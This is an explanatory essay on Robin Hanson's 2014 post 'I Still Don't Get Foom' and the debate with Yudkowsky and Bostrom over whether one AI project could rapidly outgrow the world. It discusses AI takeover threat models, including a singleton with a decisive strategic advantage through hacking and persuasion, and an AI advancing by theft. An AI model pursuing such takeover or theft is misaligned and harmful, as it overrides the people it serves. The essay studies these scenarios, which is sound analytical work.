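# Robin Hanson's "I Still Don't Get Foom" and the dispute over a local intelligence explosion

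## The claim in dispute: Yudkowsky's foom and Bostrom's takeoff

"I Still Don't Get Foom" is a July 2014 post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson teaches at George Mason University and worked for nine years as an artificial intelligence researcher before he became an economist. He wrote the post just after reading *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would follow if machines came to think far better than people, and how people might keep control of them. Hanson thought much of the book depended on a premise he could not accept, which he calls a local explosion. In this scenario, a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds a machine so weak that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat it, and within weeks the machine is strong enough to take over the world.

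Hanson asked how one small team could improve its own software faster than all other programmers put together, when those programmers are already improving software as best they can and selling much of what they make. He had raised the same objection with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky six years earlier, without getting an answer that satisfied him. He looked through a few dozen reviews of Bostrom's book to see if anyone else had raised it, and found it in two, both on Goodreads. He closed the post by asking what he was missing.

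Hanson accepts that machines will eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, and he thinks the world economy may then grow much faster than it does now. How fast AI will improve is a separate question from whether the gains will stay inside one project, and Hanson disputes the claim that they will.

### The debate of 2008 to 2013

"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in one AI's ability to a level far above everything else. He uses it like a sound effect, and it is not an acronym. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. In 2008 he and Hanson shared the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where they had a short exchange about AI in June and a much longer one in November and December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky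 2013) reprints the posts and some of the comments.

Hanson began the longer round with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help to make better tools, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted computer tools that would help his team improve those same tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting" because a mouse doesn't change its user's brain, whereas he had in mind an AI that rewrites the part of itself that does the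 thinking.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that it was worth preparing for. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10%. Even with that difference, they could agree on much of what to do, and Hanson later told an audience that somebody should be working on the possibility that Yudkowsky was right.

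That audience was at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, where the two debated live in June 2011. The motion was about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and ability grows faster and faster. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in such an explosion would quickly control a larger share of their new world than the first farmers or the first industrialists had of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people sided with him and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and many more people were undecided. Hanson took little credit for the change because he thought contrarians usually win such votes.

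MIRI published the collected debate as a free ebook in 2013. It includes a transcript of the Jane Street debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to put his reasoning in terms closer to an economist's. The writer who announced the ebook on the economics website Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson but added that superintelligence might never come.

### Why Yudkowsky expected foom

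In a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Foom" meant an AI much smarter than anything else around, able to deliver in a short time technology that would take people decades, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule. He later loosened the timing, writing that a foom that took two years would still support his argument. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. Hanson disputed "local", while most people who disagreed with Yudkowsky, by his account, disputed "fast".

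Yudkowsky's case for speed starts from what he calls an optimisation process, which is anything that can hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. Natural selection does this when it produces a cat, and an engineer does it when she designs a car. For almost all of history, Yudkowsky argued, the products of such processes have not changed the processes themselves. Cats do not change how natural selection works. Scientists add to knowledge and even to the methods of science, but their brains have the same basic design as those of the first farmers. An AI that understands its own code, however, would be capable of recursive self-improvement. If it found a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could use that method in its own thinking from then on, including its thinking about what to improve next.

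Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received grows in a straight line, y = m·t. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the investment grows at a rate proportional to its size, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential curve of compound interest. He used the example to make a qualitative point, that connecting a process's output to its input changes the shape of the curve. He did not think anyone could forecast a real AI by solving equations like these.

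The ability to rewrite itself need not help a program much. A program that makes other programs run faster can rewrite itself once, gain perhaps 50%, and then have nothing more to improve. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on how many further fissions each fission caused on average. At 0.9994 the reaction would die away, while at 1.0006, the value Fermi's pile reached, its intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would likewise either stall or take off, because a smooth and gentle rise would require an unlikely balance of diminishing returns.

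To support the expectation that returns would hold up, Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times as large, with much the same anatomy, and the two lines separated only some five million years ago. If better minds had become steeply harder to build, the step from chimpanzee to human should have taken far more time and change. A change that was small by evolutionary standards made the difference between fishing for ants with a stick and doing science, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for returns to diminish exactly at the human level. He called the comparison only a light suggestion of a critical threshold, because many separate changes can accumulate in five million years. Computers would add to the effect, since a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, while ancestral human brains took around five million years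 to grow fivefold.

All of that would also hold if a thousand AIs improved together, so it doesn't show that the gains would be local. Yudkowsky had two further arguments that they would be.

In his Jane Street debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed that the field needed about ten more major insights to build a working general intelligence, each on the scale of Judea Pearl's mathematical account of cause and effect. If the number is that small, a team with one insight that its rivals lack may have a decisive lead, and an AI that can do AI research may find the next insight before those rivals do. He liked someone else's phrase for this scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement".

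His other argument was that AIs would have trouble trading what they learned. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, so their ideas are in effect in different languages, even if both programs started from identical code. The barrier is higher if their designs also differ. In 2008 a programmer could download a database of chess games but could not buy another program's understanding of chess and plug it in. Improvements to an AI's own code would be even harder to share. AIs able to adapt one another's improvements would already be able to do AI research, and by then, on Yudkowsky's account, the foom should have begun. So the improvements, and the compounding gains from them, would stay where they were made. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI projects would keep working as they did in 2008.

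### Hanson's alternative: an economy that speeds up together

Hanson had his own reasons to expect dramatic change. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he sees the past as long stretches of steady growth broken by rare jumps to a faster rate. These jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about ten thousand, and industry about two hundred. If the pattern continued, another jump might come within the next century. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. World output now takes about fifteen years to double, so growth would be roughly two hundred to eight hundred times as fast. Hanson gave odds of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue in roughly the same way.

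Hanson concluded from the same history that the winners' share of the gains had been shrinking. The first humans displaced their rivals. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking land, and the other half from their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. The industrial revolution made parts of northern Europe powerful, but they needed suppliers and customers elsewhere, and other countries could imitate them.

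He therefore pictured a large community of AI developers with real customers, who mostly follow common standards and build on one another's work. AI improves mainly because useful content accumulates, and the more there is, the faster more of it arrives. The whole sector might then grow very quickly, and still no single project would shoot far ahead of the others. (Hanson actually expected whole brain emulations to arrive first: scanned human brains running on computers, which he calls ems. His 2014 post sets them aside.)

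Yudkowsky doubted that this economy would ever form, for the reasons about trading just given. He also denied that it would save anyone, because biological brains cannot take in new code. Even if the AIs shared all their improvements, people would be like a country that can adopt none of the new technology. Hanson objected that a local foom would need too much growth. He estimated that a machine would have to grow by more than twenty powers of ten, about sixty doublings, in roughly a week to go from less than one person's capacity to more than the world's. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong calculation, because he expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to its critical point first. It would then need to grow by two to six powers of ten to reach advanced nanotechnology, and the rest of the growth would come afterward.

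### Bostrom's model of takeoff

Bostrom gave the discussion a more orderly vocabulary. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* describes its speed with a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, gives in words:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

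Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Bostrom also marks points along the way. At the human baseline, the system matches a representative adult who has the information and tools now common in developed countries. At the crossover, its further improvement begins to come mainly from its own work rather than its makers'. At the civilization baseline, it equals the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity, and what he calls strong superintelligence lies beyond that.

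The crossover matters because it changes what determines optimization power, the numerator of the equation. Before it, optimization power depends on how many people are working on the system and how good they are. After it, suppose for simplicity that optimization power is proportional to the system's own intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential, and in some versions of the equation intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly, and if it rises faster than that, progress slows down. The slower outcomes cover quite a wide range of cases here, which is in tension with Yudkowsky's claim that a gentle rise would need an unlikely balance. However, he had several layers of feedback in mind, and this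 equation has only one.

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace went through his chapter and found his case for the faster speeds weak.

The equation has no term for competitors. The variable I could just as well stand for the combined ability of all the AI in the world, and the equation would then describe Hanson's shared growth. To get from a fast takeoff to a single winner, Bostrom also relies on the gaps between projects. Countries that set out to build nuclear weapons or rockets sometimes succeeded years or decades apart. If an AI takeoff lasts a few days and the runner-up is even a few months behind, the leader will finish before the runner-up starts. The same lead would matter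 little in a takeoff that lasted thirty years.

The leader would then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. He lists the abilities that would matter most, including hacking, strategy, persuasion, technological research and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, explains that he calls one of these a "superpower" only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. Bostrom thought the result would probably be a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, unless the projects had already joined forces on a large scale.

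So for Bostrom the local outcome follows largely from the speed, whereas Yudkowsky had separate arguments for it. Hanson objects that the leader's speed itself needs explaining, because a project cannot outgrow the world in a few days unless it has already become better at innovation than everyone else together. In the table below, "fast" means anything from minutes to a few years, which covers everything the three men consider abrupt.

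| | Local: one project pulls away | Global: many projects and firms rise together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Yudkowsky: weeks or hours, or even two years. Bostrom: a fast or moderate takeoff, probably ending in a singleton. | Hanson: a jump in growth across the whole economy, which then doubles every week to every month. |
| **Slow** | None of the three. Over decades, rivals have time to copy the leader. | Hanson, on ordinary software: piecemeal improvement that may take centuries to rival human abilities. |

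## Hanson's argument, premise by premise

Hanson published the post on 24 July 2014. It is an informal essay, and he never lists his reasons, but they come to seven claims:

1. Intelligence is average ability over many mental tasks. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining many specialised parts, which he calls modules.
2. To overtake the world, a project must innovate faster than all the rest of the world does.
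3. Better software makes it easier to write still better software, but outsiders benefit from this nearly as much as the project does. A project that keeps its improvements secret also gives up the revenue from selling them.
4. A system that is much better at innovating in general needs much better versions of thousands of modules. A project the size of the early nuclear or rocket programmes could not produce so many.
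5. Most gains in software have to wait for cheaper hardware.
6. The overall design of a system, its architecture, rarely makes a large difference.
7. No new general theory of innovation or intelligence will give one team the lead.

Hanson's argument depends mostly on his claims about feedback and the number of modules. If outsiders gain as much from each improvement as the project does, the project cannot get ahead of them, however fast everyone is moving. And if a better innovator takes thousands of separate improvements, a small team cannot build one on its own. Hanson gets "thousands" from his account of what intelligence is, so he needs that account too. He also needs his doubts about architecture and theory, because a single discovery that improved every module at once would save the team most of the work. The premise that the project must outpace the world is little more than arithmetic.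 He could drop the claim about hardware and still reach his conclusion.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project starts with one millionth of the rest of the world's capacity to innovate. It has to double that capacity about 20 times to draw level, because 2^20 is roughly a million. To do so in four weeks it must double every 1.4 days, while the world economy takes about fifteen years, so it has to grow some 3,900 times as fast. More generally, if the project doubles every P years and the rest of the world every W years, and the project starts at a fraction s of the world's capacity, then

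time to draw level = log₂(1/s) ÷ (1/P − 1/W)

The table applies this formula to a few cases, using economic growth as a proxy for growth in the capacity to innovate. The figures are illustrative and are not Hanson's.

| Project starts at | Project doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 1.4 days | 15 years | 4 weeks |
| One millionth | 7.5 years | 15 years | 300 years |
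| 1% | 7.5 years | 15 years | 100 years |
| One millionth | Half a month | 1 month | 20 months |
| Any share below half | Same as the world | Same as the project | Never |

At today's rate of economic growth, a project that grew twice as fast as everyone else would need centuries to catch up with the rest of the world. In the future Hanson himself expects, the world economy might double every month, and the same advantage would let the project catch up in less than two years. It would still have to hold that advantage through twenty doublings of the world economy while its rivals tried to copy it.

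Hanson's discussion of feedback concerns the case in the last row. He argues that if better software speeds up work outside the project nearly as much as inside, the project gains little relative to the rest of the world. He thinks this happens because a team with an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets others build on the improvement. A team could refuse to sell, but it would then have less money to grow.

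This drawback is real, but perhaps not decisive. A firm can sometimes sell what a tool produces and keep the tool to itself, which is roughly what Hanson's imaginary UberTool company planned to do. The outcome then depends on how much outsiders can learn from the product and how much of the project's own work the tool can do.

Hanson later allowed that an AI might also get ahead by theft. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage from Hanson's book on emulations in which the AI becomes better than the rest of the world at "theft or innovation", or some combination of them. The 2014 wording was too narrow, because an AI that could steal money or computers would not have to out-invent everyone. But Hanson's puzzle still applies to theft, because the rest of the world, including other AIs, is working to protect itself.

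### Why thousands of modules?

Hanson argues that people still do most of the valuable mental work because evolution gave the human brain many well-honed modules. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they call the g factor. Hanson thinks modules can explain this pattern without a single underlying ability. If most tasks use many modules, any two tasks will share some, and someone who happens to have better versions of the shared modules will do better at both. This would be true even if the quality of each module varied independently.

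He describes software in the same way. Programmers have spent about seventy years building libraries of modules. Software is often fragile, so much of their work is writing new modules that resemble old ones but run in a slightly different setting. More abstract code would work in more settings, but it is hard to write.

Hanson infers from this that a system able to perform well over a wide range of tasks "probably needs thousands of good modules", and that a much better innovator needs better versions of that many. He offers no count to support this estimate, and it does not follow from his definition, since averaging over many tasks measures intelligence but leaves open how many mechanisms produce it. Similarly, his explanation of the g factor shows that independent modules could produce the correlation, but a single general ability would produce it too.

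Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees seems to count against Hanson, because a modest change in brains had enormous results. Hanson answers that human modules are not very different from those of other primates, and that the change mattered because it let people share innovations. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, he adds that such sharing plausibly has a threshold, so a small difference in brains could set it off. If he is right, humans succeeded by pooling their discoveries, which makes their success a poor precedent for one isolated machine.

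Hanson also compared minds with economies. According to interview notes by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016), he pointed out that an innovation usually helps a firm within one industry and does not let it beat every other firm in the world. Google's software advances gave it a large advantage in its own business, but they were small next to the world economy. He thought intelligence was probably fragmented in much the same way. The comparison clarifies his view but gives it little independent support, because someone who believes in a general method of learning would deny that intelligence is divided up like industries.

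### Hardware, architecture and theory

Hanson thinks most software innovation follows hardware. Good ideas are apparently available already, but can't be used until computers are cheap enough to run them. This makes a sudden run of inventions from one team less likely, since anyone can buy a cheaper computer. It doesn't rule out a local jump, though, because a project with more money than its rivals could buy enough machines to try such an idea first. Bostrom had something like this in mind when he suggested that a project might grow by several powers of ten just by buying more hardware. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group found that odd, because a project that could profit from so much cheap hardware would presumably be using it already.

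Hanson's claim about architecture rests largely on his own experience. During his years as an AI researcher, which ended about twenty years before the post, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He saw researchers mostly rediscover variations on earlier designs, and he found that getting a lot of detail right mattered more than the choice of architecture. This testimony is useful, but the systems he saw were all far below human ability, and the word "reasonable" leaves room for a design that nobody had yet tried.

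Bostrom describes how such a design might go unnoticed. Suppose a system has both specialised techniques and a general reasoner, and uses whichever works better on a given problem. While the techniques work better, the reasoner can improve for years without visible effect. Once it outperforms them, the whole system starts improving at the reasoner's pace. The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey thought this was the most interesting part of the chapter but considered the scenario unlikely, because general-purpose software seemed to him harder to speed up than specialised software.

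Hanson's fullest case against a breakthrough in theory is in a follow-up post, *Irreducible Detail*. He argues that some fields contain much detail that no simple general theory will capture. Finance theory, for example, describes the overall distribution of returns but also implies that predicting a particular asset's return is usually very hard, since anyone who could do it cheaply would make a fortune. He also doubts there is a general way to break all codes, because there are so many possible codes and so many ways to find weaknesses in them. He says much the same of thermodynamics, ecosystems and innovation, then extends the argument to intelligence. If most of the value in intelligence comes from accumulating many expensive parts, there may be no powerful theory for one project to find first. He calls this the main reason he is sceptical of foom.

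A reader commented that the examples are of two kinds. Thermodynamics sets a fixed limit on prediction, whereas a market changes in response to each new theory and becomes as hard to predict as before. Hanson doesn't explain whether intelligence is more like thermodynamics or a market. Predicting details is also different from acquiring them, since a theory of learning would not have to contain the facts about every task if it described an efficient way to learn them. Hanson replies in the July post that a project much better at learning would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. His objection to a general theory therefore depends on his view that learning itself comes in many separate kinds.

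McCluskey's *AGI Foom* (2014), which Hanson linked to as thoughtful commentary, looks for evidence on whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. McCluskey gave most weight to data compression, which several researchers regard as a good model of intelligence. On the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files, compression improved by 20% over the first seven years of records but by less than 2% over the four years between the last two entries. Programs that solve SAT problems, a type of logic puzzle, improved faster, taking about 19% less time each year across competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011. Progress in computer chess was erratic, which suggested fewer and larger insights, though none was large compared with the total improvement over fifty years. McCluskey also thought the Flynn effect, a long rise in human IQ scores, was too steady to come from a few big insights.

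Most of this favours Hanson. But the software records describe whole fields, so they help in estimating the size of insights but are little help in judging whether one team could keep an insight to itself. McCluskey also thought the difference between the software and biological evidence suggested a one-time shift to faster growth when software reached human level. He warned against forecasting from a single historical pattern, and thought this criticism might apply to Hanson's own use of past jumps in growth.

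### The blacksmith and the emulation

Hanson illustrates his conclusion by imagining someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and waves it in the town square until everyone bows. The picture is silly because industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places, with thousands of people to run it. Hanson thinks it is just as silly to picture one project inventing superintelligence, because if intelligence is only a name for having many good modules, "there's no one place to improve it".

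The story assumes that intelligence is like industry in the relevant way, so it can't be evidence for that similarity. One difference is that a project with one capable AI could run as many copies of it as it had computers for, while a blacksmith could not copy a factory. Bostrom lists such digital advantages, and Hanson replies that all software has them, including the software of the project's rivals.

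Hanson makes an exception for ems, which are emulations of scanned human brains. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the first one that fully works could bring a sudden gain. It would also put all the modules of a human brain into machines at once, without anyone having to invent them. He therefore finds a sudden jump plausible for ems and limits the post to ordinary software, which Bostrom thought fairly likely to come first.

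The exception is consistent with the rest of his argument, but it also shows a limit of the argument. Needing thousands of modules is an obstacle to a project that has to write them, but it would be less of an obstacle to one that could copy human abilities in bulk by some other means. Bostrom suggested something like this when he wrote that an AI able to read at great speed might improve quickly by reading the whole internet. In the reading group, one participant asked why such an AI would not have read most of it already, on its way up to human level. If it had, reading would still give machines a great deal of human knowledge, but gradually and where competitors could see it.

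### Is Hanson fair to Bostrom?

Hanson writes that much of *Superintelligence* is about a project that could take over the world "within a few weeks". Bostrom's claim is broader, because a moderate takeoff in his sense could last years. Even a takeoff that slow would require very fast growth. In the illustrative example, a project that took three years to catch up would have to double every 55 days, about a hundred times as fast as the world economy. But over three years a project could also raise money and hire people, so it would not have to rely only on the tiny share of resources it started with. Its rivals would also have three years to respond.

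Hanson also seems to misread Bostrom's graph of a takeoff, which shows the levels for one human and for all of humanity as flat lines. He infers from the flat lines that the project is not sharing its innovations and that the tools available to everyone else are hardly improving. But the definitions he quotes fix both levels at present-day abilities, so the lines would be flat whatever the rest of the world did. This correction helps his case, because a project that crosses the upper line has matched humanity as it is today, and by then the rest of the world, with its own AI, may be well above that line.

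In a note added on 5 November 2014, Hanson praised Bostrom's analysis of what would follow from foom but wrote that Bostrom's book contains no argument for expecting it, only some factors that might make it more or less likely. Two weeks earlier, Katja Grace had set out such an argument in *Superintelligence 6*, in ten steps, some of which she had to supply herself. In outline, the argument is that AI research gets no harder around human level while the effort going into it increases, so progress stays rapid until crossover, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. After that, the effort grows with the AI's ability, and if the difficulty does not rise much, superintelligence follows. The stages before and after crossover each take between minutes and years.

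Bostrom does argue for a fast takeoff, but none of the ten steps mentions a competitor. His only additional argument for a single winner is the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Hanson's note is overstated, but he is right that the book never explains how one project would out-innovate everyone else.

Grace was not persuaded, and considered the fifth step the most controversial: either rapid progress before crossover will already be explosive, or crossover is close. To show how far off crossover can be, she imagined that Google made its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small takes a very long time to have a noticeable effect. It would be much stronger if Google's products also drove its employees' cars, planned their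 meals and organised their thoughts, because a 10% improvement to all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive. An AI that did most of a laboratory's research would be such a product, so the example does not settle what would happen once one exists.

Grace also modelled a project that starts at a tenth of the world's size and gets most of its improvements from the world. It reaches crossover only once it is larger than the world. This is close to Hanson's objection, since a project that depends on everyone else's tools has to become enormous before its own contribution dominates. A project that supplied all its own inputs would be past crossover from the start, but it would have to do without everyone else's work.

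She then checked whether extra effort speeds up a technology's progress. She chose renewable energy before looking at the results, and found surprisingly little relation between its progress and government research funding, which had jumped around 1980. This is only one case, and it concerns money spent on human researchers, but Miles Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* (2015), a largely admiring review, cites her finding alongside Hanson's post as a reason to think Bostrom had not settled the matter. Brundage also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI might run into a wall of growing complexity, perhaps the same one that keeps whales and elephants from being superintelligent despite their larger brains. Bengio's doubt is about how far AI can go, so it would apply equally to one project or a thousand cooperating ones.

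Hanson had asked how a small project could out-innovate the world, and none of these writers explained how. McCluskey came closest to saying why the question got so little attention. In his *Book review* (2014) of *Superintelligence*, he wrote that he disagreed with Bostrom about the chance of a single winner almost entirely because he expected a slower takeoff. Readers who accepted the fast takeoff Bostrom expected had little reason to ask separately about competitors.

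Hanson's view of foom also affects what he thinks people should do about AI. In *Regulating Infinity*, another follow-up, he discusses futurists who want a superintelligent computer to rule the world and keep later generations, including AIs, from drifting away from human values. One of their reasons is that such a computer will probably take over suddenly anyway, so people should work out how to control it. Hanson rejects this reason because he rejects foom. He accepts that faster change and longer lives will bring more conflict over values, but he doubts that people can yet coordinate well enough to control how values change.

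## Is intelligence many parts or one method? The evidence since 2014

When Hanson wrote his post, nobody had built a machine that did many kinds of mental work well. He based his claims about modules, architecture and hardware on evidence from brains, economies and ordinary software. AI researchers have since built systems that provide much more direct evidence about those claims. The first one he and Yudkowsky argued over was a program that plays the board game Go.

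### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at Go. It used two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal connections. One network suggested moves and the other judged positions, and the program had learned partly from expert games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had a single network and started with only the rules, without learning from any human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that it became superhuman after three days of playing against itself and beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs).

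Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. Hanson had said that accumulated knowledge and specialised components matter more than architecture, but DeepMind discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got a stronger player. Yudkowsky argued that human knowledge had not been an obstacle to rapid gains in this case. He added that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years, without any self-improvement. He had not expected this himself and had lost money betting against it.

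Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. Commenters on his post added that both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the rules determine exactly who has won. Few jobs have these features. The method also worked for other games, and after about a day of training a version of it beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. But one commenter estimated that it had roughly five thousand times Stockfish's processing power, and said that Stockfish might have improved about as much with the same hardware.

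Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He expected others to follow but doubted that any would be the last one needed, because programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools. He accepted that architecture can matter a great deal within a simple tool, and said he had meant that it matters less in the large systems people build from such tools.

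This was a fair answer for a program that could only play Go. But it treats every new tool as one more item on a list, and a tool that could learn most tasks would make the rest of the list unnecessary. Hanson thought that neither view could easily be proven wrong, and that the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. A reader then suggested two findings that would favour Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

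### Language models and the complexity test

Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in a text, provide a record of the second kind. Nearly all of them use a version of one design, the transformer, from 2017. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post a few years later, thought much of it applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 combined a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power, and could do a wide range of tasks without separate training for each. GPT-3 followed a year later and was substantially better, mainly because it was bigger. It still lost to the best specialised system on many individual tasks, but no earlier system had done so many tasks passably.

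The same general design now writes code, translates and answers questions about medicine, and nobody wrote a module for each. By the test Hanson accepted, this counts against him. He once called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He also expected AIs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began after Eurisko, is a huge database of facts entered by hand in a logical notation. Language models can use ordinary writing without Cyc.

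A defender of Hanson could answer that the complexity is still there, in the billions of numbers that training sets inside the network, and that these perhaps amount to thousands of modules. This would save his description of intelligence but weaken the argument he based on it, which was that a small team could not invent so many modules. If a training run produces them together, the team has to invent only the training method and pay for the run.

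His emphasis on content has held up much better. AlphaGo Zero did not need human games, but a language model starts by learning from a large share of everything people have written. The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on the data, more than for work on the architecture. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see the whole map, also needed human games to get started.

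Companies have since gone further and paid for new content. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the recent gains to billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other experts. These experts write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write specialists' knowledge directly into code. This approach looks much like Hanson's picture of progress, in which AI gains one skill after another.

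According to Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the companies hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of simulated settings, will teach a model to solve problems it has never seen. If that works, the many tasks will have taught one broad ability, but Hanson was closer to the truth if each new job keeps needing its own training data. Patel objects that people do not have to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

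In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Peter McCluskey cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests, but better at learning from others. McCluskey asked why a large human advantage in general intelligence would be so hard to see at that age, and he became more confident in Hanson's view that people pulled ahead by sharing what they knew. Language models partly fit this view, since they got much of their ability from the shared human record. But they absorbed it in months through a single learning method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

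Yudkowsky has said that reality turned out to be further to his side of the debate than his own position was. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how much such systems improve with more computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as having argued in the debate that people can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the collected debate and could not find that argument. Yudkowsky did say there that an AI with human-level ability in one demanding field would be able to learn many others. That claim is about the breadth of the AI's abilities and leaves open whether its design would be simple.

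He also concluded that if scale alone can carry a system to human level and somewhat past it, there may be a period of very capable AI before any foom begins, which makes foom less urgent. Others on the forum LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, reject his way of measuring. One commenter wrote that deep learning, the approach behind all these networks, mostly doesn't fall between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions and contradicts each of them in a different way. That seems right, because Hanson did not expect one simple method to cover so many tasks, and Yudkowsky did not expect the method to need so much human writing and so many chips.

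### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is the most careful attempt to decide who predicted better. To avoid picking convenient quotations, the reviewer used only the 700-page collection of the debate and looked for claims about which strong evidence had emerged in the following fifteen years. Hanson or Yudkowsky had made most of these claims more than once. For each, the reviewer asked which man's view would have made the outcome more surprising. Five claims seemed fairly easy to judge.

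| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Review favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No, it manipulates words it does not understand | Yes, AI mainly lacks knowledge | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or ems? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
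| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The two calls that went against Hanson do little direct damage to his 2014 post, which never relies on Cyc and sets ems aside. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that Hanson's position has become less relevant because machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading. That applies to his forecasts about ems, but not to his question about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. The three calls in his favour matter more because they concern whether one project's gains spread to others.

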